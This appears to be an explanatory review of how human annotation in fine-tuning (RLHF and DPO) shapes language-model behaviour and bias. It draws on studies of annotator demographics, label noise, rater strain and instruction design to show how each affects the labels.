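# Inclusive Annotation Schemes and Bias Introduced in Fine-Tuning

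## How do people's labels shape a fine-tuned model, and who gives them?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and human judgement shapes much of how chatbots built on these models respond. A company first trains a model on an enormous body of writing. It then pays people to write sample answers, rate the model's answers, or pick the better of two, and trains the model further on those answers, ratings and choices. This later round of training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, is called fine-tuning. The people are called annotators, or in many papers labellers or raters.

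Annotators disagree about what makes an answer good, and a company has to make many choices before it collects any labels. An annotation scheme is the set of those choices: who labels, which items they label, what instructions and options they get, and how their labels are combined. An inclusive annotation scheme aims to recruit annotators from the groups a model serves and to keep their views from being lost in later steps. Experiments can test how far such schemes reduce bias, but understanding the experiments requires some knowledge of how labels are collected and used in fine-tuning.

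### From label to behaviour

Developers first pre-train the model to predict the next word in text gathered largely from the web. The resulting base model continues any text fluently but does not consistently answer questions. It also tends to reproduce the patterns of its source material, including harmful and prejudiced speech, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and still one of the fullest public accounts of fine-tuning. It describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, annotators wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model was trained to imitate them. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, the model generated candidate answers,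 and an annotator ranked four to nine of them from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the records of which answer the annotator preferred in each pair are called preference data.

The team used the preference data to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The last step was reinforcement learning. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model's scores entirely replaced annotators' labels for these prompts.

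The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If answer 1 has score s₁ and answer 2 has score s₂, then

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. The probability depends only on that difference, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same result as scores of 12 and 11. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the annotators' choices.

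The make-up of the annotator pool affects the reward model's scores, as an invented example shows. A user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents. Answer A focuses on the career and answer B on family duty. Suppose 100 annotators each compare the same two answers, and that career-minded annotators prefer A 90% of the time while the others prefer it 20% of the time. If 80 annotators are career-minded, A wins 76 comparisons and the fitted reward gap is about 1.15 in its favour. If the groups are equal in size, A wins 55 and the gap shrinks to about 0.2. If only 20 are career-minded, A wins 34 and the reward model scores B higher.

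Many developers now use a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes the language model on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it. The attraction is practical, since a reward model is hard to train well and a poor one spoils everything after it, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The derivation in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from a known fact about the reinforcement-learning step. That step includes a penalty, of strength β, for straying from the starting model. Whatever the reward r, the model that best balances reward against penalty has the form

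p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p_old(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to the prompt, p_new(y) is the probability after training, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. The resulting formula needs no reward model, only the probabilities of the two answers before and after training. DPO adjusts the language model directly so that preferred answers gain probability relative to rejected ones.

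Annotators play the same role in DPO as in training a reward model. DPO uses the same comparisons and the same formula, so Coyne treats almost everything about annotation for reward models as true of DPO too.

The expression for p_new also shows that training can greatly amplify a slight preference. Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02. With the gap of 0.2 from the evenly mixed pool above, the optimal model would multiply the odds of answer A against answer B by exp(10), or roughly 22,000. Real training runs stop short of that optimum, but a 55 to 45 split among annotators can still lead the model to give answer A almost every time.

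Fine-tuning a model on people's labels takes little computing power compared with pre-training. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation), while pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640. Yet annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. These annotators came from the team that had supplied the training labels, but a separate group who had produced no training data had much the same preferences. So a fairly small number of people strongly influenced how the model behaved.

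### Five choices, five ways to tilt the result

A company that recruits annotators through one or two platforms can choose only from the people who work there, and screening narrows the pool further. Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates partly on how often they agreed with the researchers, both in flagging sensitive text and in ranking answers, with a loose cut-off at 75%. Such a test excludes careless workers, but also careful ones whose judgments differ from the researchers'.

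Instructions to annotators can affect a model in ways nobody intended. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the cause was their own instruction to annotators to reward humility about what one knows. Annotators may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may then have learned to score them higher. The team did not test this explanation, but it is plausible.

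Label options determine what an annotator can record. If a form offers only two choices, an annotator with no preference must still pick one. Even when a form allows ties or weak preferences, developers often discard them. The InstructGPT team dropped ties, and in 2022 Anthropic left out comparisons marked with the weakest preference and counted all the others equally. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) documents that practice in a survey of how developers collect feedback. As a result, decisive annotators contribute more training data than hesitant ones, and if some groups are more decisive than others, those groups have more influence on the model.

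Annotators see prompts and candidate responses. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's models on its website. For most of the project, OpenAI took those customers from a waiting list whose first members were its own employees. More than 96% of the data was in English. Concerns that these customers never typed in received no labels. The candidate responses also limit what the labels can express, since an annotator who dislikes every answer can only choose the least bad.

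Merging, or aggregation, turns several people's labels into one. A majority vote gives the same result for a 6–4 split as for a unanimous ten. Disaggregated labels preserve the difference by keeping each annotator's answer separate. Training a reward model also merges labels, even without an explicit vote. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single annotator each, because of cost, and the reward model fitted one set of scores to everybody's choices. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the average preference may be the wrong target, and that for text affecting a minority group, one might want to give more weight to annotators from that group.

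### What agreement between annotators can tell

Developers commonly check labels by measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how much more often annotators agree than they would by chance. A popular measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

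Many papers instead report plain percentages, which look better. The annotators who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Choosing at random between two options would produce 50% agreement, so the chance-corrected figure is about 0.45, ignoring ties. Ouyang and colleagues called the rate quite high given the difficulty of the task, and it is close to the 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries. But in more than a quarter of comparisons, a different annotator would have produced a different training example.

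Whether that is a defect depends on what the labels are for. Coyne argues that agreement measures make sense when annotators should converge on a standard, such as a fact or the designers' wishes. They are inappropriate when annotators are meant to represent the range of opinion in a population, because disagreement is then part of what the designers want to record. High agreement can also come from a pool of similar people, although the InstructGPT figures do not clearly support this. The separate annotators, who had not taken a screening test, agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened ones, at 77.3%.

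In a more direct check, the same team split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% on annotators whose choices were in the training data to 69.6% on the group left out. This small drop is somewhat reassuring, but all five groups had come through the same recruitment and screening, so the result is weak evidence about people whom that process would have excluded.

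### Three meanings of bias

"Bias" covers several different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Three of them matter here.

A model's views are skewed when its answers reflect some groups' opinions more than others'. Chalkidis cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which fine-tuned models of the time came closest to the views of liberal, well-off and well-educated Americans.

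Unequal service means that the model works less well for some groups. For example, InstructGPT could follow instructions in languages other than English but often answered in English, which was a problem only for people who wrote in those other languages.

Stereotyping is the tendency to link groups with fixed traits or roles. Ouyang and colleagues measured it with Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two sets of paired sentences. An unbiased model should assign equal probability to both sentences in a pair. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on this measure, and it did worse when told to be respectful. The researchers saw no clear pattern, however, and thought the instruction might simply have made the model more certain overall. Under the same instruction, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, even though it did not improve on stereotyping.

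Each of these faults can come from pre-training or fine-tuning, and researchers usually find out which by giving the base model and the fine-tuned model the same test. By that comparison, InstructGPT inherited its stereotyping from GPT-3, and fine-tuning did not remove it. But the tilt towards the views of educated liberals seems to have appeared during fine-tuning, because in the work that Chalkidis cites, the base models' views were closer to those of people with low incomes and moderate opinions.

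Comparing a model's bias before and after fine-tuning cannot show which part of fine-tuning changed it, because the annotators, their instructions, the prompts and the training algorithm are all introduced at once. Isolating the annotators' effect requires varying the annotators while keeping everything else fixed. Bias from annotators also mixes with bias from pretraining, because the responses they compare usually come from a pretrained model. Annotators who want to avoid stereotypes can only pick the least stereotyped response the model produced.

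### Who the annotators are

OpenAI was fairly open about its annotators at first. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported a survey of 21 of them, who came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. For the later InstructGPT project, the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling firm. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people alert to the concerns of different groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging.

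Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. Half were men and 44% women. About 53% described themselves as Southeast Asian, 32% as White and 11% as Black; nobody identified as Indigenous or Middle Eastern. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or over, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, so these figures describe the team only roughly at best. The researchers wrote that the group was clearly not representative of the people who would use the model or be affected by it.

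Anthropic's early annotators, by contrast, all lived in the United States, according to Chalkidis; 68% were White, and more than 70% had a degree. Anthropic gave them no strict definition of "helpful" or "harmless" and let them interpret the words themselves, whereas OpenAI wrote detailed guidelines and answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. The two laboratories were working in the same year, and both published the details of their schemes.

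That openness did not last. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) up to August 2025 and found no information on the make-up of the annotators behind recent models. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said it worked with several data-work platforms that hire and manage the workers, and described the kinds of tasks the workers do.

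A broader audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items, 34 of which cover the resources used to build a model, including data workers' instructions, pay, location and legal protections. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of those 34 points, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. One company earned all 34, which shows that disclosure is possible. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though the team also made several criteria stricter, which may explain part of the drop. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted submitted a report, down from 74% the year before. Even a full score would leave out information relevant to bias, because the item on data workers does not cover their age, education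 or opinions.

Most of what outsiders know about today's data labellers comes from journalists and campaigners, who focus more on pay and working conditions than on the content of the labels. The best-known early report, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), described outsourced work to make ChatGPT less toxic. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) found that data labelling is a common job in Nairobi, often for a few dollars a day. Sama, a large employer there, has had contracts with Meta and OpenAI.

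The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed such workers from 30 countries, told the news agency AFP that they are generally between 18 and 30, are poorly paid for their level of education, and mostly live in low-wage countries. The same article, Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), also describes a better-paid tier that has emerged as models improve. Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, advertised for biologists, Malay speakers and programmers who work in Spanish, at $30 to $50 an hour. Much of the work in these reports consists of tagging images or moderating content, so the figures are not a profile of the people who compare chatbot answers.

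*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is an advocacy report by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity. Its figures describe only the 160 US data workers who answered its survey. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those working to an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. Tired or hurried annotators may well label by whatever is quickest to judge, though the survey did not measure this.

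The most recent account of a leading laboratory's scheme, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), draws on a leak. Cox reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to work on real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of candidate responses. Under the guides Cox saw, responses should give accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and the work includes training ChatGPT to flatter its users less. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's past activity, which in some cases includes where the person may live. InstructGPT's annotators could not see the context in which a prompt arose. Knowing more about the user might help an annotator judge an answer from that user's side, though it also reduces the user's privacy. Anthropic confirmed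 to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

People no longer supply all the labels. In AI feedback, a language model writes the judgements or comparisons instead of a person, usually by applying the developer's written principles. Chalkidis found that Meta and Alibaba acknowledged that most of their fine-tuning data for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 came from models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic did not explain in their 2025 documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 how they used human labels, if at all. Cox's reporting shows that OpenAI was still using human ratings a year later.

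## How much do annotators' backgrounds explain their labels?

The make-up of an annotator pool can bias a model only if people from different backgrounds label differently. Several large experiments since 2021 have found that, on average, they do. But most of the differences are small, and knowing a person's group doesn't help much in predicting how they will label a given text. In most of these experiments, annotators judged whether content was toxic or unsafe rather than which of two chatbot answers was better, so the results are indirect evidence about preference data.

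### Average differences between groups

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English (a family of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing but no slurs. The annotators also filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including empathy, traditionalism, support for unrestricted speech, and racist beliefs, which were measured as resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality.

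Annotators' racist beliefs explained their ratings of the anti-Black posts far better than their race did. Annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to rate the posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in the ratings that racist beliefs accounted for, about 26% for offensiveness and 33% for racism. Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and White annotators rated them 3.59. That gap is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large, but it corresponds to only about 1% of the variation. The two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly.

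The attitudes that predicted labels varied with the kind of post. The researchers had expected White annotators to rate posts in African American English as more toxic, but found no such difference. Racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with rating these posts as racist. For posts with swearing, the best predictor was traditionalism, with a correlation of 0.25. A pool balanced by race could therefore still be unbalanced in the attitudes that affect the labels.

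A second experiment was closer to ordinary labelling work, with 571 posts, 173 annotators and six labels per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, though the evidence was statistically weaker, perhaps because each attitude was now measured with a single question instead of a full scale. Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in them. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the team described the comparison as a pilot.

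Pei and Jurgens (2023) studied a wider range of tasks in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 labels from 1,484 people recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race. Some annotators rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments or the politeness of work emails. Others rewrote emails to sound more polite or answered questions about a passage.

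In the offensiveness task, 262 people rated 1,500 comments on a scale from 1 to 5, and Pei and Jurgens estimated how ratings of the same comment varied with the annotator's characteristics. Black annotators rated comments about 0.29 points more offensive than White annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them about 0.31 points more offensive than people aged 18 to 25. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly, whereas in the experiment by Sap and colleagues, women found the anti-Black posts more offensive than men did. Education made no clear difference to offensiveness ratings, but in the politeness task, annotators with a degree rated the same email about 0.14 points less polite than those who had stopped at high school.

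Pei and Jurgens also compared their annotators' average ratings with the comments' scores from an earlier project. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, so they suspected that most of the original annotators were White. Group size could also produce this pattern. Each comment received about nine ratings, so in a pool that mirrors the US population, it would usually have several from White annotators and at most one from a Black annotator. An average of several ratings varies less by chance than a single rating, so it will usually correlate better with any benchmark.

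Researchers need many more labels per item to compare small groups reliably. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides them for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part of the dataset, 123 US annotators, recruited for a spread of ages and ethnic groups, each judged the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. The team removed 19 annotators for poor work, which left judgements from 104 annotators for each conversation. A second part covers 990 conversations, each judged by 60 to 70 annotators in the United States and India.

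The researchers also compared the annotators' majority label for each of the 350 conversations with the verdict of Google's in-house safety experts. The two differed on 34% of conversations. In almost all of these, the experts marked the conversation unsafe and the majority marked it safe; the reverse happened in only 4% of conversations. A diverse pool therefore does not automatically produce stricter labels. The labels may be more lenient if developers take a majority vote, because the vote discards concerns that only some annotators share.

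Aroyo and colleagues concluded that some demographic characteristics influence views of safety more than others. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), which analyzed US and Indian annotators' ratings of 1,340 conversations, found that these characteristics also interact. For example, the effect of gender varied with ethnicity and age, and the effects of all three varied with how harmful the conversation was.

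Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment built around such combinations. Their paper, *Whose View of Safety?*, introduced DIVE, a set of 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts. They recruited equal numbers of people from 30 groups, each a combination of gender, age band and ethnicity, and based their main results on 637 annotators. Each annotator rated about 50 images, scoring separately how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

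If a man and a woman from this pool rate how harmful the same image is to themselves, the woman has a 0.55 probability of giving the higher rating, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For a Black and a White annotator, the figure is 0.57. For annotators from the youngest and oldest age bands, it is 0.503, which is statistically significant but makes almost no practical difference. All these gaps shrank when annotators estimated what others would find harmful, falling to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White annotators. The wording of a question can apparently make a difference between groups look smaller than it is.

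Annotators grouped by more than one trait sometimes had more distinctive views than those grouped by a single trait. The team divided the agreement within each group by the agreement between its members and everyone else, so a score above 1 means that members agreed more with each other than with outsiders. Young annotators scored about 1.04, Black annotators 1.12, and young Black annotators nearly 1.4. Groups defined only by age and gender showed no significant effect.

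Rastogi and colleagues then simulated a typical safety check, in which a company averages about five ratings per image. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one ethnic group and five from everyone else, and counted the images that the group would probably flag and the others would pass. Of the 450 images in the bias and stereotypes category, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 (roughly one in 18) that the other annotators rated as safe. Annotators trained in safety policy and two automatic safety classifiers also missed many of the bias cases that the diverse pool considered harmful.

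These figures probably overstate the differences on everyday material. The DIVE team deliberately chose images on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and Pei and Jurgens oversampled moderately offensive comments, because they expected backgrounds to matter most there.

### Why group membership predicts individuals poorly

A real difference between groups can be almost useless for predicting one person's label. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B judge whether a post is toxic, and 55% of group A say yes, compared with 45% of group B. The gap of 10 percentage points is about 4.5 times its standard error, so chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 such experiments. But group membership accounts for only 1% of the variation in the labels, and someone who guesses "yes" for every member of A and "no" for every member of B will be right only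 55% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

Recruiting 100,000 people would make the gap between the groups more certain but would not improve the guesses, because significance depends on the sample size as well as the size of the gap. Sometimes knowing a person's group does not help at all. If 70% of group A and 60% of group B say yes, the best guess for everyone is "yes".

The same small gap can still decide a merged label. In the first version of the example, a majority vote among 101 people from group A would come out as "toxic" about 84% of the time, compared with about 16% for 101 people from group B. The composition of a pool can therefore matter even when group membership predicts individual labels weakly. Because that prediction is weak, a few members of a group cannot safely stand in for all the others.

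The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group averages help predict individuals' labels. They used about 112,000 toxicity labels that 5,002 Americans had given to online comments, and trained three kinds of model to predict each person's labels on comments that person had not labelled in the training data.

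The first model had a shared component that processed the text and a separate final layer for each annotator to capture that person's labeling habits. The second added a layer for each demographic group, so all annotators aged 25 to 34 shared one, for example. The third had the same extra layers but assigned people to groups at random. Evidence that demographics helped would require the second model to beat both others, since an improvement over the first alone might have come merely from the second model's larger size.

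It did not beat either of the other two models by a significant margin. For women's labels, the three models scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100 on a measure that weights toxic and non-toxic labels equally. For men's labels, they scored 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. Results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar.

The experiment measures what group information adds to a record of an annotator's own labels, which averaged about 22 per person. That record already reflects any effect of the person's age or gender. Orlikowski and colleagues concede that group averages can still serve as a starting estimate when nothing else is known about a person. They also concede that they tested one characteristic at a time. The DIVE results suggest that combined groups might have done better.

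*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) compared how much the text and the annotator influence sexism labels. Six people had labelled each of 6,920 English and Spanish tweets as sexist or not. A statistical model using only the annotators' demographics predicted 48.8% of labels correctly, no better than chance. A model that also accounted for differences between tweets and between individual annotators predicted 73.7% correctly.

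The team reported that the tweet accounted for about 92% of the variance in labels, and demographics together with residual error for the remaining 8%. Their own estimates suggest a different division. The variance is 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for individual annotators and 0.30 for language, and a model of this type also has a fixed error variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The 92% figure is the share of the first three together:

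(33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30) / (33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29) = 92.3%

Tweets alone account for about 79%. Another 13% comes from stable differences between individuals that their recorded demographics did not capture. The last 8% is the error term, so this calculation gives no estimate of the share due to demographics. It does support the broader conclusion that content matters most, and it indicates that annotators differ a good deal in ways a demographic form would miss.

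Mohammadi and colleagues nevertheless found some large group effects. The odds of a "sexist" label (its probability divided by that of a "not sexist" label) were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White annotators. The odds ratio was 0.46 for Latino annotators compared with White annotators, and 0.06 for people living in Africa compared with people living in Europe.

Even an effect this large can matter little overall because the tweets vary so much. The table applies the published estimates to male graduates aged 18 to 22 living in Europe and gives the probability that each would call a tweet sexist. The clear cases lie one standard deviation above and below the typical tweet.

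| Tweet | White annotator | Black annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly not sexist | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Typical | 42% | 80% |
| Clearly sexist | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The odds ratio is about 5.5 in every row, but it changes many labels only in the middle row. Preference data may well behave similarly. The choice of annotators can decide which answer is preferred when both are defensible, but it hardly matters when one is plainly better.

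The individual ratios are less certain than the general pattern. In the results table, the Latino and African estimates are significant at the 5% level, but the Black estimate is not. The ethnic and regional effects also work in opposite directions, combining to a ratio of about 0.3 for a Black annotator living in Africa. If most of the Black annotators lived in Africa, it would have been hard to estimate the two effects separately.

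The study also gives a reason for caution about earlier results. In the model without individual differences, every demographic effect looked highly significant, including a tiny one for gender. Once the model allowed for differences between annotators, the effects of gender and age were no longer significant. Pei and Jurgens allowed for differences between comments but not between annotators, although each annotator rated 50 comments. Their analysis therefore treats 50 ratings from one unusually strict person as independent evidence about that person's group, and probably overstates how certain the smaller differences are.

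### Values or error

The variation that demographics don't explain could come from differences in values, but also from carelessness, confusion or indifference. The distinction matters because an inclusive scheme is meant to preserve only the differences in values. Aroyo and colleagues admit that their data do not yet separate sincere disagreement from noise. They removed annotators who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but such checks catch only the most obvious cases.

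In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) propose interpreting disagreement between annotators according to the kind of task. Some tasks have an answer anyone can observe, such as how often a name occurs in a document, so disagreement is error. On others, such as saying what an ambiguous photograph shows, annotators can reasonably disagree even when guidelines define the categories well. The most subjective tasks, such as identifying sexist or political language, require annotators to draw on their own experience and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll argue that developers should record and use disagreement on these tasks because it is information about the people the model will serve.

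Developers can identify the kind of disagreement they have by running a small pilot and checking whether the task design caused annotators to differ, whether the instructions were ambiguous, and whether a clearer explanation would remove the difference. If a clearer explanation would not remove it, the task probably depends on personal judgement. One of the paper's examples is a classifier meant to separate opinions about religion from facts. Nearly everyone would call "Easter is a Christian holiday" a fact. A sentence expressing pity for some men and ending "Bless them!" is harder to classify, and Kraus and Kroll expect its labels to vary with where annotators live and what they believe.

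Forcing annotators to agree can make labels worse. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers whose rules for classifying television violence were so detailed that their annotators agreed closely. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same class as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, and few viewers would have grouped them together.

Kraus and Kroll concede that subjective tasks also contain noise, and they recommend training, practice rounds and short sessions to reduce it. But their test classifies whole tasks, so a developer still has to decide which individual labels are noise. A link between labels and demographics doesn't settle this, because accuracy also varied with age, race and education in POPQUORN's reading-comprehension task, which has right and wrong answers. Pei and Jurgens point to unequal schooling as a likely reason. So when two groups label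 differently, they may hold different values, or one group may have found the task harder.

Another approach is to check whether people give the same answer when asked again. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels do not record a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, often to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and that the same people may answer differently a few months later. Others form an opinion on the spot, influenced by the question's wording.

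The team looked for such answers in two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which they rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. They searched for pairs of identical or similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

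To explain the inconsistencies, the researchers sorted 44 PRISM cases in which both the prompt and the response were identical. They attributed 25 to the absence of any real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. Four looked like misunderstandings or careless reading, and one like a genuine view that was still unsettled. The researchers sorted the cases by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to prefer something, so inconsistent scores for a greeting counted almost by definition as a lack of preference. The proportions are therefore only a rough guide.

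In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. According to the paper's summary, this filtering also moved mean ratings by over 13 points. In the analysis, however, 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If both halves contributed equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that gap, or between six and seven points.

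That is still a considerable shift, and Ghafouri and colleagues take it as evidence that inconsistent labels bias the result instead of cancelling out. But part of the link could come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt above 90 has almost no room for ratings to differ by 15 points, so they will look more consistent than someone who uses the whole scale. The analysis of similar prompts also rests on only seven pairs, and the prompts in some pairs really did differ in how harmful they were.

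A developer who filters out inconsistent annotators may therefore remove a point of view along with the noise. The lenient annotators could be inattentive, or they could see some of these requests as harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. As far as the data show, the filter would not mainly remove people from one demographic group, because demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in consistency.

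Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons of chatbot answers reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better, and that a preference formed on the spot can still carry some information. They acknowledge that consistency checks don't detect annotators who steadily apply different meanings of the same word. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean comforting could both pass every check and still disagree. Whether filtering improves a reward model remains untested. Their cheapest suggestion is to show annotators a small share of items twice, so that developers can estimate the noise before they interpret disagreement as a clash of values.

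Repeated items might also reveal whether a person's judgement changes with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that tired or distressed annotators may prefer different answers than they would when rested. They expect people under sustained strain to favour answers that immediately acknowledge emotions, validate unconditionally, and delay practical advice. If so, a model could learn to respond this way to distressed users, whether or not it is good for them.

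Individual fluctuations would mostly average out over many labels, but strain shared by a whole workforce would push many labels in the same direction. If a fraction f of labels comes from strained annotators, and strain raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. In one of the paper's illustrations, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, so a pair of answers that would have split annotators 50–50 splits them 53–47, which gives a reward gap of about 0.12. With the penalty strength of 0.02 that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the theoretical optimum would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by about 400.

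Shared conditions also reduce the amount of independent information a large workforce provides. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in teams of 200, and judgements within each team have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard formula from survey statistics, these annotators provide about as much information as 48 unconnected people. Nobody has measured this correlation among annotators of preference data, so the figure only illustrates the effect a modest correlation could have.

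Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis, without data of their own. They note that the public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and that it is unclear how often people who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions. They also list other possible explanations for an emotionally warm model, including that the company deliberately built it that way.

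Their proposed audit would check whether labels drift over a working session and whether they change after an annotator has seen a run of disturbing prompts. Timestamps can approximate session length and breaks, and the recent share of sensitive prompts can approximate exposure. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions. Outsiders can test parts of it by checking whether models become unusually validating on prompts about grief or loneliness but not on neutral ones. The most direct test would track whether the same annotator's preferences change as exposure to distressing material builds up, but this requires individual work records that companies do not normally publish.

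## How do instructions and task design change the labels?

The same person may label the same text differently when the instructions, the screen layout or the available options change. Developers control all three, and rewriting a form costs far less than recruiting different annotators. Most of the experiments on these effects, like those on annotators' backgrounds, concern hate speech and offensive language rather than comparisons of chatbot answers.

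### Personal judgement or a written standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing annotators. In descriptive annotation, they give their own judgement, and the labels record a range of views, much as a survey does. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one view set out in the developer's guidelines. A researcher who wants to know which posts people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

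The team randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one using detailed guidelines and the other using only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
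|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

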